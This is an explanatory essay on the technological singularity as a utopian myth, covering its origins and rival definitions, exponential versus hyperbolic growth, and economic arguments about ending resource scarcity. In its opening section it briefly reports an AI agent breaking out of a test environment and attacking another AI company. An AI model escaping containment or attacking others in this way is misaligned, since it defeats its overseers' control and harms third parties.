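# The Technological Singularity as a Utopian Myth: Arguments For and Against

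## What is a technological singularity, and what makes a belief a utopian myth?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes so fast that nobody can predict what life will be like afterwards. Mathematicians first discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and science-fiction writers and futurists later popularized it. Many people who expect a singularity also expect it to bring cheap energy, cheap goods and an end to most disease. Many critics call that expectation a myth, although they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

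In July 2026 two of the best-known figures in the AI industry said that the singularity had already arrived. "We are now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on the social network X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that both statements appeared days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Musk had said much the same in January. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st, but conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", according to Kahn (2026) in *Welcome to the singularity*. In December Altman said that humanity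 was "on the eve of the singularity", which contradicts his July statement unless the meaning of the word had changed.

It shifts easily because the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the threshold as AI that can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defined it as the moment when AI gets better than humans at generating results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun, by which he meant that science and technology were progressing at a pace humans struggle to keep up with (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*).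 Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, set a stricter threshold than any of these, requiring the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models in the Hugging Face attack did neither, since they were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. People who agree on the facts of that attack could still disagree about whether the singularity has come, because they define it differently.

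### Where the idea comes from

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is a single sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gives no mechanism or date, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

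I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed a mechanism for the singularity in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Researchers now call this process of AI systems improving AI systems recursive self-improvement.

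The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge connected the word to the mechanism in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good and used "singularity" for the moment at which "our models must be discarded" because a new reality has taken over. The cause would be minds greater than human ones, which could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In a parenthetical remark, he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and said that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The paper that made the term famous therefore presents material plenty as what people might get if the singularity did not come.

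Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, wrote a bestseller about the idea, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He holds that each new technology emerges faster than the one before, and calls this the law of accelerating returns. *Technological Singularity* (Mareš, 2026) summarises the predictions he derives from this law, which are that AI will match human intelligence around 2029 and the singularity will follow around 2045. In Kurzweil's singularity, people also merge their minds with machines, and he makes large promises about energy, food and materials.

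### Three meanings under one word

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he had founded. The reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum, match each school to its best-known author.

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). Technological change feeds on itself, so each period brings more of it than the last. In its strong form the claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that people can therefore forecast it.
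- The intelligence explosion (Good). Machines that design better machines set off a runaway rise in intelligence.
- The event horizon (Vinge). Once minds greater than ours are shaping events, our predictions fail. The image comes from black holes, whose event horizon is the boundary beyond which no outside observer can see.

These three meanings of "singularity" are less compatible than their shared name suggests. Kurzweil extrapolates a smooth curve to predict a singularity in 2045, while Vinge argues that prediction eventually becomes impossible. Good's intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow progress, provided that machines eventually became able to design better machines. Evidence for one meaning is therefore often not evidence for another. For example, a chart of falling computing costs supports Kurzweil's claim but has little bearing on Vinge's.

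The computer scientist Amnon Eden, who edited a 2013 collection of essays on the singularity with several colleagues, looked for what careful accounts of it have in common. Eden and colleagues' definition has three parts: some quantity, accelerating growth in it, and a discontinuity in human history to which that growth leads. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) adds superintelligence, which was implicit in the earlier definition and means an AI (or an enhanced human) far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This definition is useful because anyone who announces a singularity has to say what is growing. For Good it is intelligence, for Kurzweil it is the number of computations per second that a dollar buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson it is the economy. The definition also allows someone to accept some parts and reject others. Eden reports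 that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the arrival of superintelligence need not be more important than earlier leaps in complexity.

Altman's version does not fit this definition well. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he expected the transformation to unfold gradually, with each new AI ability soon becoming routine. This version keeps the acceleration but removes the discontinuity, or at least spreads it out so much that nobody living through it would notice a break. Quiroz-Gutierrez argues that anyone who thinks this way can count each new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. This makes the claim hard to test, because every advance can be taken as confirmation.

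### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument over whether progress will "run away" depends on the difference between two kinds of growth. Here, x is the quantity that is growing, t is the time in years, k is a constant, and dx/dt is the rate at which x is rising.

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx. The speed of growth is proportional to x, so the percentage rate never changes, and x doubles about every 0.69/k years. Money at fixed compound interest grows this way. The quantity can become enormous, but it never becomes infinite.

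Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx². Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of kx, which rises as x rises. An intelligence explosion would require roughly this pattern, with more capable machines raising the percentage rate at which machines become more capable. The solution to the equation is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which goes to infinity as t approaches the date T.

Suppose x starts at 1 and both curves begin growing at 5% a year, so k is 0.05. T is then 20 years away for the hyperbolic curve.

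| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 20 | 2.7 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. For the first decade, though, the curves are close together, and noisy measurements would make it hard to tell which one the quantity was following.

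No real quantity becomes infinite. Some input would run short first, or the equation would stop describing what happens. The infinity at year 20 is best read as a sign that the formula must fail by then, and in that limited sense it resembles Vinge's point at which models "must be discarded".

Exponential growth does not imply a singularity, though advocates often speak as if it did. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that a technological singularity is not a mathematical one, since many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adds that "exponential growth in intelligence" depends on the scale, because the same progress is a straight line if intelligence is measured by its logarithm. The hyperbolic curve, however, still goes to infinity at T on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth can still produce large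 changes. A quantity growing at a steady 5% a year, compounded continuously, increases about 148-fold in a century. But forecasting such growth is different from forecasting a runaway, and it requires weaker assumptions.

### Utopian beliefs and three senses of myth

Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 as a pun on the Greek for "no place" and "good place", and "utopian" still has both meanings. People call a belief utopian because it describes a society free of the main causes of human misery, or because they think such a society is impossible. The word is safest as a description of the future a belief predicts, because including impossibility in the definition would settle the question before anyone had looked at the evidence. In that sense, much singularity talk is plainly utopian. Eden describes one version in which our descendants overcome disease, ageing, hunger and most other present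 sources of misery. According to Sanders, Altman told interviewers in December 2026 that society would get "way richer" and that people looking back in 20 or 30 years "will not believe how bad we have it".

Belief in a singularity need not be utopian, however, since someone may expect an intelligence explosion and dread it. Vinge thought the era after a singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities.

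"Myth" is harder to define. In everyday speech, a myth is a falsehood that many people believe, such as the idea that lightning never strikes the same place twice. To show that the singularity is a myth in this sense, a critic needs facts about AI, economics and physics. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2045 against the outcome, but a critic can show that the reasons for it are bad or that something known to be true rules it out.

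Scholars of religion use the word "myth" differently. Mareš explains that for the historian of religions Mircea Eliade, a myth is a living symbolic experience that lifts people out of everyday life towards the sacred. The British philosopher Mary Midgley, in *The Myths We Live By* (2003), described myths as imaginative patterns through which people interpret the world, and found them in science as well as in religion. A myth of this kind gives life meaning, and it may be true or false. Mareš can therefore argue, without contradiction, that the singularity works as such a myth whether or not it ever occurs, and call Vinge's 1993 forecast "remarkably prescient" in the same article. The relevant evidence for this sense of myth is what believers hope for, how they live, and what they do when a predicted date passes.

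The French critic Roland Barthes gave the word "myth" a political sense in *Mythologies* (1957). In his sense, a story is a myth when it makes a social arrangement look natural, so that nobody thinks to ask who chose it. One of his examples is a magazine cover on which a young Black soldier in French uniform appears to salute the flag. The picture makes the French empire, which people had built and could dismantle, look like a fact of nature. Mareš similarly asks whether technology elites use the singularity as a pretext to justify their ambitions for power. Vinge invites this suspicion when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would defeat any law against it. If that is so, no company has to answer for building it. Altman's remarks of December 2026, however, call for limits on "how fast and how far" AI may go in improving itself, which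 implies that people can control the outcome. To show that the singularity is a myth in Barthes's sense, a critic has to show who tells the story, who gains by it, and which choices it hides, whether or not the forecast is right.

### The four claims

A person who says that the singularity will end scarcity is making at least four claims, and each of them could fail separately.

1. Acceleration: AI progress is getting faster.
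2. Runaway: the acceleration will feed on itself until it becomes an intelligence explosion.
3. The end of scarcity: an intelligence explosion would supply energy, materials, land and food so cheaply that hardly anyone need go without.
4. The good society: people would live well in the world that resulted.

Walsh, for example, expected in 2016 that AI would surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but argued that there would be no runaway. A runaway in software might leave mines, farms and power lines growing at their old pace. Each would then be a bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up and that limits the speed of the whole. Abundance might also come without a runaway, if ordinary growth continued for long enough.

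Public statements tend to move from one claim to another. Clark defined the singularity by the pace of progress, and some of the evidence in the speech concerns pace. For instance, researchers at Anthropic now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This supports acceleration but does not by itself establish a runaway, and it gives even less support to the "great wealth" that Clark went on to forecast. Clark did keep the forecast of wealth separate from the other claims, warning of "potentially great peril" and telling the bankers and officials in the audience that humanity would share in the benefits only with foresight and restraint.

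## How is a singularity supposed to end resource scarcity?

Resource scarcity means that there is not enough energy, material, land or food to meet all wants at no cost. Every society so far has lived with it. In a post-scarcity society, most goods would be so cheap to make that everyone could have them almost free. Greater intelligence does not increase the amount of copper in the ground, so people who expect a singularity to end scarcity need to explain how smarter machines would make goods cheaper. The strongest version of their argument has six steps.

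1. Machines take over invention, so better designs and methods arrive much faster.
2. Robots build robots, which makes labour and equipment cheap.
3. Cheap labour and better designs make energy cheap, mainly by capturing sunlight.
4. Cheap energy turns poor ores, seawater and waste into usable supplies.
5. Precise manufacturing makes more out of less material.
6. Space and virtual goods supply what the Earth cannot.

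Ray Kurzweil has argued for all six. The American engineer Eric Drexler did the most to develop the ideas about manufacturing and space, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk rely mainly on robots and energy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and writes that with these two "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else".

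### The older quarrel about limits

People argued over whether human ingenuity can overcome natural limits long before anyone proposed an intelligent machine. In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus pointed out that an unchecked population doubles at regular intervals, and assumed that food production could grow only by a fixed amount in the same time. If both start at 1, and every 25 years the population doubles while the food supply grows by 1, after 200 years the population is 256 and the food supply is 9. Malthus expected misery to hold the population down to what the food could support.

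Farmers did far better than Malthus assumed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich renewed Malthus's warning in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Since then the population has doubled, but food production per acre has nearly tripled, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of the Earth, Part 2*. A prehistoric hunter-gatherer needed perhaps 3,000 acres, whereas a third of an acre now feeds the average person.

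The modern debate dates from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders. Donella Meadows and colleagues simulated world population, industry, farming, pollution and resource use, and in their standard run growth ended in collapse during the twenty-first century. Adding plentiful nuclear energy and recycling did not prevent collapse, because pollution then ended growth. When they also added strict pollution controls, a shortage of farmland ended it instead.

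The economist Julian Simon became the best-known opponent of this view. He was a cornucopian, someone who believes that ingenuity will keep supplying what people need even though resources are finite. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that a shortage raises prices, which leads people to look for new deposits, substitutes and ways to use less. He thought this search usually leaves people better off than if the shortage had never happened. For example, people want copper for what it does, such as carrying telephone calls, and glass fibre can do that too. Simon was writing about human minds, but the case for a singularity extends his reasoning to machines. If ingenuity is what makes raw materials useful, then machines that multiply the supply of minds should also make more resources available.

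Drexler came to the subject as someone who took the warnings of scarcity seriously. In the 1970s, according to The Space Review, he supported the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies as an answer to *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he attacks the modellers for ignoring future inventions. He recalls a 1981 seminar at which someone asked Mihajlo Mesarovic, co-author of the second report to the Club of Rome, whether his model allowed for even one breakthrough comparable to aircraft or computers. Mesarovic said it did not. The criticism is fair to Mesarovic's model but less fair to *The Limits to Growth*, which did test optimistic assumptions about technology, though nothing as radical as self-copying machines.

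Drexler's book also shows why this solution appeals to people who worry about depletion. He criticizes the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who concluded from the laws of thermodynamics that people must use as little energy as possible and that poor countries should give up hope of reaching American levels of abundance. Drexler replied that the Earth could support a civilization "far larger and wealthier than any yet seen" while suffering less harm. Anyone who accepts this can believe that oil is running out and the climate is warming without asking people to consume less or poor countries to stay poor.

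Musk's car company, Tesla, has made the idea its corporate mission. Its *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) says that "growth is infinite", that growth in one area need not mean decline in another, and that new technology can remedy shortages. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says He’s Removing ‘Sustainable’ From Tesla’s Mission* reports that on Christmas Eve 2025 Musk changed the plan's slogan from "sustainable abundance" to "amazing abundance" because the new wording was "more joyful".

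### Inventions and robots

The argument starts from I. J. Good's observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. If AI systems could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, Altman writes, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". Kurzweil gives an example in a 2024 essay for *The Economist*, which Bownds (2024) reproduces on a blog with the warning that it is "wild-eyed". Kurzweil writes that people had discovered about 20,000 stable inorganic compounds by November 2023, when GNoME, an AI system from Google, raised the number to 421,000. The example supports the claim that AI can speed up the search for materials, but the additions are mostly computer predictions, and chemists still have to make the compounds and find out whether they are useful.

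Someone also has to carry out the designs. Altman imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and that those robots then run the entire supply chain. They dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and staff factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. If their number doubled every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years and about eight billion, roughly one for every person alive, in thirteen.

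At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that robots would outnumber people. According to the forum's transcript, he said that economic output is the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, and that in the "benign scenario" people would run out of things to ask for. Sun (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Outnumber Humans* that Musk called AI and robotics the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living. His formula has no separate term for materials and energy, but robots can produce nothing without them, so the productivity figure has to account for both.

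In 1986, Drexler had described the same kind of doubling for much smaller machines. He imagined a molecule-sized device in a bottle of chemicals that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion devices. With enough chemicals, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the bottle would run out long before then.

Self-replicating robots would also run into the limits of their surroundings. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of machines that copy themselves, models their growth with the logistic equation, which in its usual form is dN/dt = RN(1 − N/K). N is the number of machines, R is their growth rate without limits, and K is the largest number that the surroundings can support. While N is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the machines multiply exponentially. As N approaches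 K, that term approaches zero and growth stops. Faster invention and better robots raise R, but this only makes the machines reach the limit sooner. To end scarcity, they also have to raise K.

### Energy from sunlight

Altman calls energy one of the two fundamental limits on human progress, and expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as robots take over building data centres. Musk likewise named energy as a limiting factor for AI at Davos, according to MBE Institute's *Why technology could shape a more 'abundant future'* (2026). Altman does not specify a source for this energy in his essay, as the German technology news site heise noted, adding that he and OpenAI were investing in fusion. Kurzweil has answered in much more detail, proposing solar power.

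Kurzweil begins with the supply of sunlight. In 2005 the world used about 14 trillion watts, while about 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight fell on the Earth. He expected demand to reach about 30 trillion watts by 2030, which would require 0.03 percent of that sunlight, according to the extract from *The Singularity Is Near* in *Ray Kurzweil on future energy* (2005). This figure assumes that no energy is lost. If solar panels receive an average amount of sunlight and turn a fifth of it into electricity, they would have to cover about 770,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Turkey. They would need a lot of glass and metal, but there is enough land for them. Kurzweil suggested using a few percent of the world's unused deserts, according to Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil*.

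The second part of his case is solar power's growth rate. In an interview for the environmental magazine Grist, Kurzweil told Feeney (2011) that solar supplied half a percent of the world's energy and had been doubling every two years for 20 years. Eight more doublings would multiply that share by 256, to 128%, so solar could cover existing demand in 16 years. He allowed another four years for rising demand, which puts the date at 2031. In the 2024 essay, he reports that solar cells cost 99.7% less per watt than in 1975. He also reports that worldwide capacity is about two million times larger, which gives some support to the long-run pace because it works out to about one doubling every 2.3 years.

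By 2024, however, Kurzweil had changed the argument. In his essay, he says solar energy does not yet dominate because the materials are still too expensive and inefficient, and batteries are not quite cheap enough to store power from day to night and from summer to winter. He expects AI far smarter than people to find the best materials, after which solar energy could be "almost free". In 2011 he had expected solar power to take over by continuing an existing trend, but now the last stretch depended on superhuman AI taking over invention first. This makes his forecast for energy no more certain than his forecast for AI.

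### Water, food and metals

Kurzweil argues that cheap energy would relieve many other shortages. "We are awash in water," he told Feeney, but most of it is dirty or salty, and cleaning it takes energy. With enough clean water and power, he expects food to become plentiful too, through AI-run vertical farms, where robots tend plants on stacked shelves without soil, and factories that grow meat from animal cells. When Feeney asked whether longer lives would overload the planet, Kurzweil answered that the technologies that extend life would also expand resources and make them very cheap.

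Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions for inventors, and the journalist Steven Kotler generalize the point in *Abundance* (2012). Their example is aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust but hardly ever occurs as pure metal. In the 1850s it was so precious that Napoleon III is said to have kept the aluminium cutlery for his most honoured guests and given the others gold. In 1886 two inventors independently found a way to extract it with electricity, and it became cheap enough to throw away. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that resources are often scarce because they are hard to get at, and that technology makes them accessible. They thought technology could meet everyone's basic needs, and more, within a generation.

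Aluminium is a good example but a favourable one, because the metal was abundant and only the method was missing. A smelter still uses around 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram, so the price fell a long way and then levelled off at a point that depends largely on the price of power. Cheaper power would lower it again. For an element that is rare in the crust, miners have to crush far more rock per kilogram, so the same approach needs much cheaper energy to work as well. In the *Economist* essay, Kurzweil expects robots to lower the cost of mining and AI to replace expensive rare-earth elements with common ones such as zirconium, silicon and carbon.

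### Building with atoms

Drexler makes the most radical proposal for using less material. In *Engines of Creation* he describes assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build objects to an exact plan by positioning reactive molecules one by one. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* contains a more conventional-looking design, a small factory with fixed machinery. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, simple organic molecules would enter at one end, ten stages of increasingly large machines would join them into larger and larger parts, and a product weighing about a kilogram would come out after about an hour. Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) describes a garage-sized factory that makes cars, according to a review from the Foundation for Economic Education.

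If such factories existed, the savings could be very large, because steelmaking takes enormous amounts of energy and today's factories haul bulk materials from place to place. In *Ray Kurzweil on future energy*, Kurzweil foresees tabletop factories that make clothes, computers and solar panels "essentially at the cost of raw materials", mainly cheap carbon. He thinks solar panels a few thousandths of a millimetre thick might eventually cost a penny per square metre, which would make energy cheaper too.

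Drexler himself acknowledges that molecular machines can rearrange atoms but cannot change one element into another, because chemical forces barely affect the atomic nucleus. A product that needs copper will still need it, so the method relieves a shortage only where engineers can redesign the product around common elements. Drexler also warned, in an article for the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, that "revolutionary results will not come quickly". The economist Robin Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, writes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias that little in the book is likely to be very wrong. But a design can be consistent with physics and still be very hard to build, and 34 years after *Nanosystems* nobody has built the factory. Advocates of a singularity reply that a superintelligence would solve this kind of engineering problem, so this step again depends on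 creating a superintelligence first.

### Space, and goods made of information

If the Earth's resources run short, proponents look to space. Drexler calculates in *Engines of Creation* that asteroids hold enough material to build a thousand times the Earth's land area, and that the Sun gives off about a billion times the power that reaches the Earth. Kurzweil expects robots to assemble huge solar panels in orbit that would beam power to Earth as microwaves.

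Drexler nevertheless writes that "Malthus was essentially right". Nothing travels faster than light, so the region that a civilization can reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed. Its volume grows as t³, which is a rate of 3/t. After 1,000 years that is 0.3% a year, and it keeps falling. A population that grows at any steady percentage rate must eventually outgrow the resources within reach. Drexler says this would happen within one or two thousand years, and calls unlimited exponential growth "a fantasy, even in space".

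On Earth the limit comes sooner, because all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can radiate only so much of it. Kurzweil cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that people could use about 10¹⁵ watts, about 70 times consumption in 2005, without disrupting the climate. Consumption growing 3% a year would reach that level in roughly 145 years. The most ambitious writers in this tradition promise a very large increase in what people can have, but some of them say plainly that it would be finite, and the engineering Tesla relies on does not support its claim that "growth is infinite."

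Virtual goods might escape some of these limits. Drexler thinks that music, mathematics, software and stories have no natural end, because their value depends on novelty and on standards that keep changing. Kurzweil adds that even in physical products a growing part of the value is information, which costs little to copy. A society whose people mostly wanted more songs and simulated worlds could keep getting richer without mining much more ore, although it would still need electricity to run the computers. Its people would also have to be content with virtual goods, and those who want something physical, such as a house by the sea, may not accept a virtual substitute.

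### What intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gives the most cautious version of the promise in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate, and guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. His dream scenario for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in about a decade. But he rejects what he labels "the Singularity", the idea that the world would change within days, because he thinks progress depends on more than intelligence.

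Amodei lists several things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and machinery run at their own speed, and experiments on them take time. Some questions lack data, and thinking can't substitute for measurements from a particle accelerator that nobody has built. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow down many projects, and the laws of physics cannot change. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles, but not all of them, and only over time.

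His list suggests where the chain would slow down. An AI might design a better solar cell overnight, but a factory has to make it, a power company has to connect it, and neighbours may object to the solar farm. Kurzweil disagrees that political opposition would hold it back. When Feeney asked him about gridlock, he replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had not affected exponential growth in computing, and that people would buy solar power for economic reasons once it was cheaper than coal. He has a point about existing trends, since the measured curve already includes past delays. But a singularity requires much faster progress than the old trend, and the curve cannot show that delays would shrink to match.

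Drexler was similarly restrained about what plenty would achieve. In a 1991 book, he and his co-authors wrote that wealth from molecular manufacturing "won't end economic problems any more than past increases in affluence have", and that debt, trade wars and oppression could all continue.

### How far would a price fall?

A hypothetical example shows how much of the promise depends on each step. Suppose a product sells for $100, of which $60 pays for wages, $25 for equipment, and $15 for land, ore and energy. Robots then reduce the cost of labour and equipment.

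| Change | Wages | Equipment | Land, ore and energy | Price | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $25 | $15 | $100 | 1 |
| Wages and equipment fall by 90% | $6 | $2.50 | $15 | $23.50 | 4.3 |
| Wages and equipment fall by 99% | $0.60 | $0.25 | $15 | $15.85 | 6.3 |
| Wages and equipment cost nothing | $0 | $0 | $15 | $15 | 6.7 |
| The same, and the rest falls by half | $0 | $0 | $7.50 | $7.50 | 13.3 |

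A sevenfold fall in the price of nearly everything would be one of the largest gains in living standards in history, but it would not end scarcity. The table also shows that better robots alone soon stop lowering the price much. Going from a 90% saving to a 99% saving takes less than $8 off the price, and all further savings together take off less than a dollar. To make the product a hundred times cheaper, the cost of land, ore and energy has to fall fifteenfold as well.

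A defender of the chain can fairly object that the prices of ore and energy also include labour and equipment, such as miners and turbines. Suppose that $5 of the $15 pays for land and $10 for ore and energy, and that labour and equipment account for 85% of the $10. Free robots would cut the $10 to $1.50. The product would then cost $6.50, about a fifteenth of the starting price, without any new discovery about materials.

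The remaining $6.50 pays for things that no worker or robot made, such as a site near a city or a deposit of rich ore. More productive robots cannot lower this part of the price, and it might rise. People who spend much less on everything else can bid more for the same sites. If the bidding doubled this part of the price, the product would cost $13 and half of the fifteenfold gain would be gone. Kurzweil's common elements, Drexler's asteroids and virtual goods all address this part of the price by offering substitutes for the scarce site or the rich ore.

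## Can knowledge make up for finite resources?

Even robots that cost nothing could not make goods almost free if every product still needed something scarce. That promise depends on whether something plentiful can replace what is scarce, and in 1974 economists worked out conditions under which it could. *The Limits to Growth* and the oil crisis had drawn several prominent economists to the subject (Groth, 2007). Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, complained of being "suckered into reading The Limits to Growth", as Couix (2019) recounts in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, a history of the dispute that followed. Solow, Joseph Stiglitz (another future Nobel laureate), and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, working together, all asked whether a society can live well indefinitely while using up a non-renewable resource.

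### The models of 1974

The models describe an economy that produces goods and services worth Q each year from labour, capital K (machines and buildings), and a flow R of some resource such as oil or copper. The resource is finite, so total future use cannot exceed what is in the ground. The number of workers can be held constant here.

Everything then turns on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is a number for how easily capital can take the place of the resource. Suppose the resource becomes 1% more expensive compared with machinery. If firms respond by using 2% more machinery per tonne of the resource, σ is 2. If they manage only half a percent more, σ is 0.5. A standard production function with a constant σ is

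Q = (aKᵖ + bRᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

and a and b are weights that add up to 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Q = Kᵃ × Rᵇ, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function.

In this example, a is 0.75, b is 0.25, and K, R and Q all start at 1. The table gives the capital the economy needs to keep output at 1 as it uses less of the resource.

| Resource use per year | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
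|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.49 | 4.50 |
| 25% | 1.36 | 1.59 | impossible |
| 1% | 1.69 | 4.64 | impossible |
| 0% | 1.78 | impossible | impossible |

Enough machines can replace the resource entirely when σ is above 1, but they help only up to a point when σ is below 1. With σ at 0.5, a unit of the resource can never yield more than four units of output, however much machinery works on it. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use could then support at most 400 years of today's output.

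Solow studied σ = 1 because the answer is immediate for other values. At σ = 1 the economy always needs some of the resource, but a tiny amount is enough if there is enough capital. He showed that a constant population can then sustain constant consumption forever without new technology, if the exponent on capital is larger than the exponent on the resource.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose the exponents are 0.25 for capital and 0.05 for the resource, with labour making up the rest, and capital is initially worth three years' output. Each year people invest 5% of output in new capital, the rule that the economist John Hartwick later derived for this case. After 60 years capital has doubled, and keeping output constant takes 1/32 of the original resource use, because 2 to the power 0.25/0.05 is 32. After 180 years capital has quadrupled and resource use has fallen to about a thousandth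 of its original level. Total use over all future time is 15 times the first year's use, so a stock that would run out in 15 years at today's rate would last for ever. If the exponent on the resource were larger than the exponent on capital, total use would have no limit and any stock would run out.

In real economies, owners of capital receive far more income than owners of mines and oil wells, so Solow's condition looks easy to meet. But such a strong conclusion should raise doubts about the equation. The table's three columns stay fairly close while resource use is above half its starting level and diverge only when the resource becomes very scarce. Solow and Stiglitz relied on estimates from past data that put σ above 1. By 1979 Stiglitz had conceded that a pessimist could expect σ to fall as resources became scarcer, and Couix argues that data from times of plenty cannot rule this out.

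Dasgupta and Heal, in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that a society might fail to choose a sustainable path even when one exists. If people give less weight to their descendants' welfare because it comes later, then at σ = 1 the plan they judge best lets consumption shrink towards zero. They also considered a breakthrough that arrives at an unknown date and ends the need for the resource. In the simplest version, expecting such a breakthrough has the same effect as caring less about the future, so the best plan is to use the resource faster. Anyone who confidently expects a singularity in 2045 has the same reason to leave less oil and copper for 2100. If the singularity doesn't come, people in 2100 will have less of the resources they still need.

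### Technology that stretches the resource

Inventors can build machines that stand in for a resource, or find ways to get more out of each tonne of it. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, named technical change, substitution and the advantages of large-scale production as forces that offset natural limits.

If technology raises the usefulness of each unit of the resource by a constant percentage g every year, people can cut their use by g a year and still get the same service from it. Total use over all time is then the first year's use divided by g. At 1% a year, a stock equal to 100 years of present use is enough forever, and at 5% a year, 20 years' worth is enough. This works even when σ is 0.5, so such progress can sustain an economy in which machines are poor substitutes for materials.

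A growing population makes the condition stricter. In Stiglitz's model, where σ is 1, consumption per head can stay constant only if the population grows more slowly than λ/b. Here λ is the yearly rate at which technology raises output, and b is the exponent on the resource. If λ is 0.1% and b is 0.05, λ/b is 2%, so a population growing at 1% a year could keep its standard of living.

Later evidence suggests that economies adapt to scarce resources mainly by improving technology. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated from postwar American data that firms can hardly substitute capital and labour for energy in the short run. But energy-saving technology improved much faster after oil prices rose in the 1970s. This supports Julian Simon's view that shortages lead to inventions, and is also the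 best economic argument for expecting a great deal from machines that invent.

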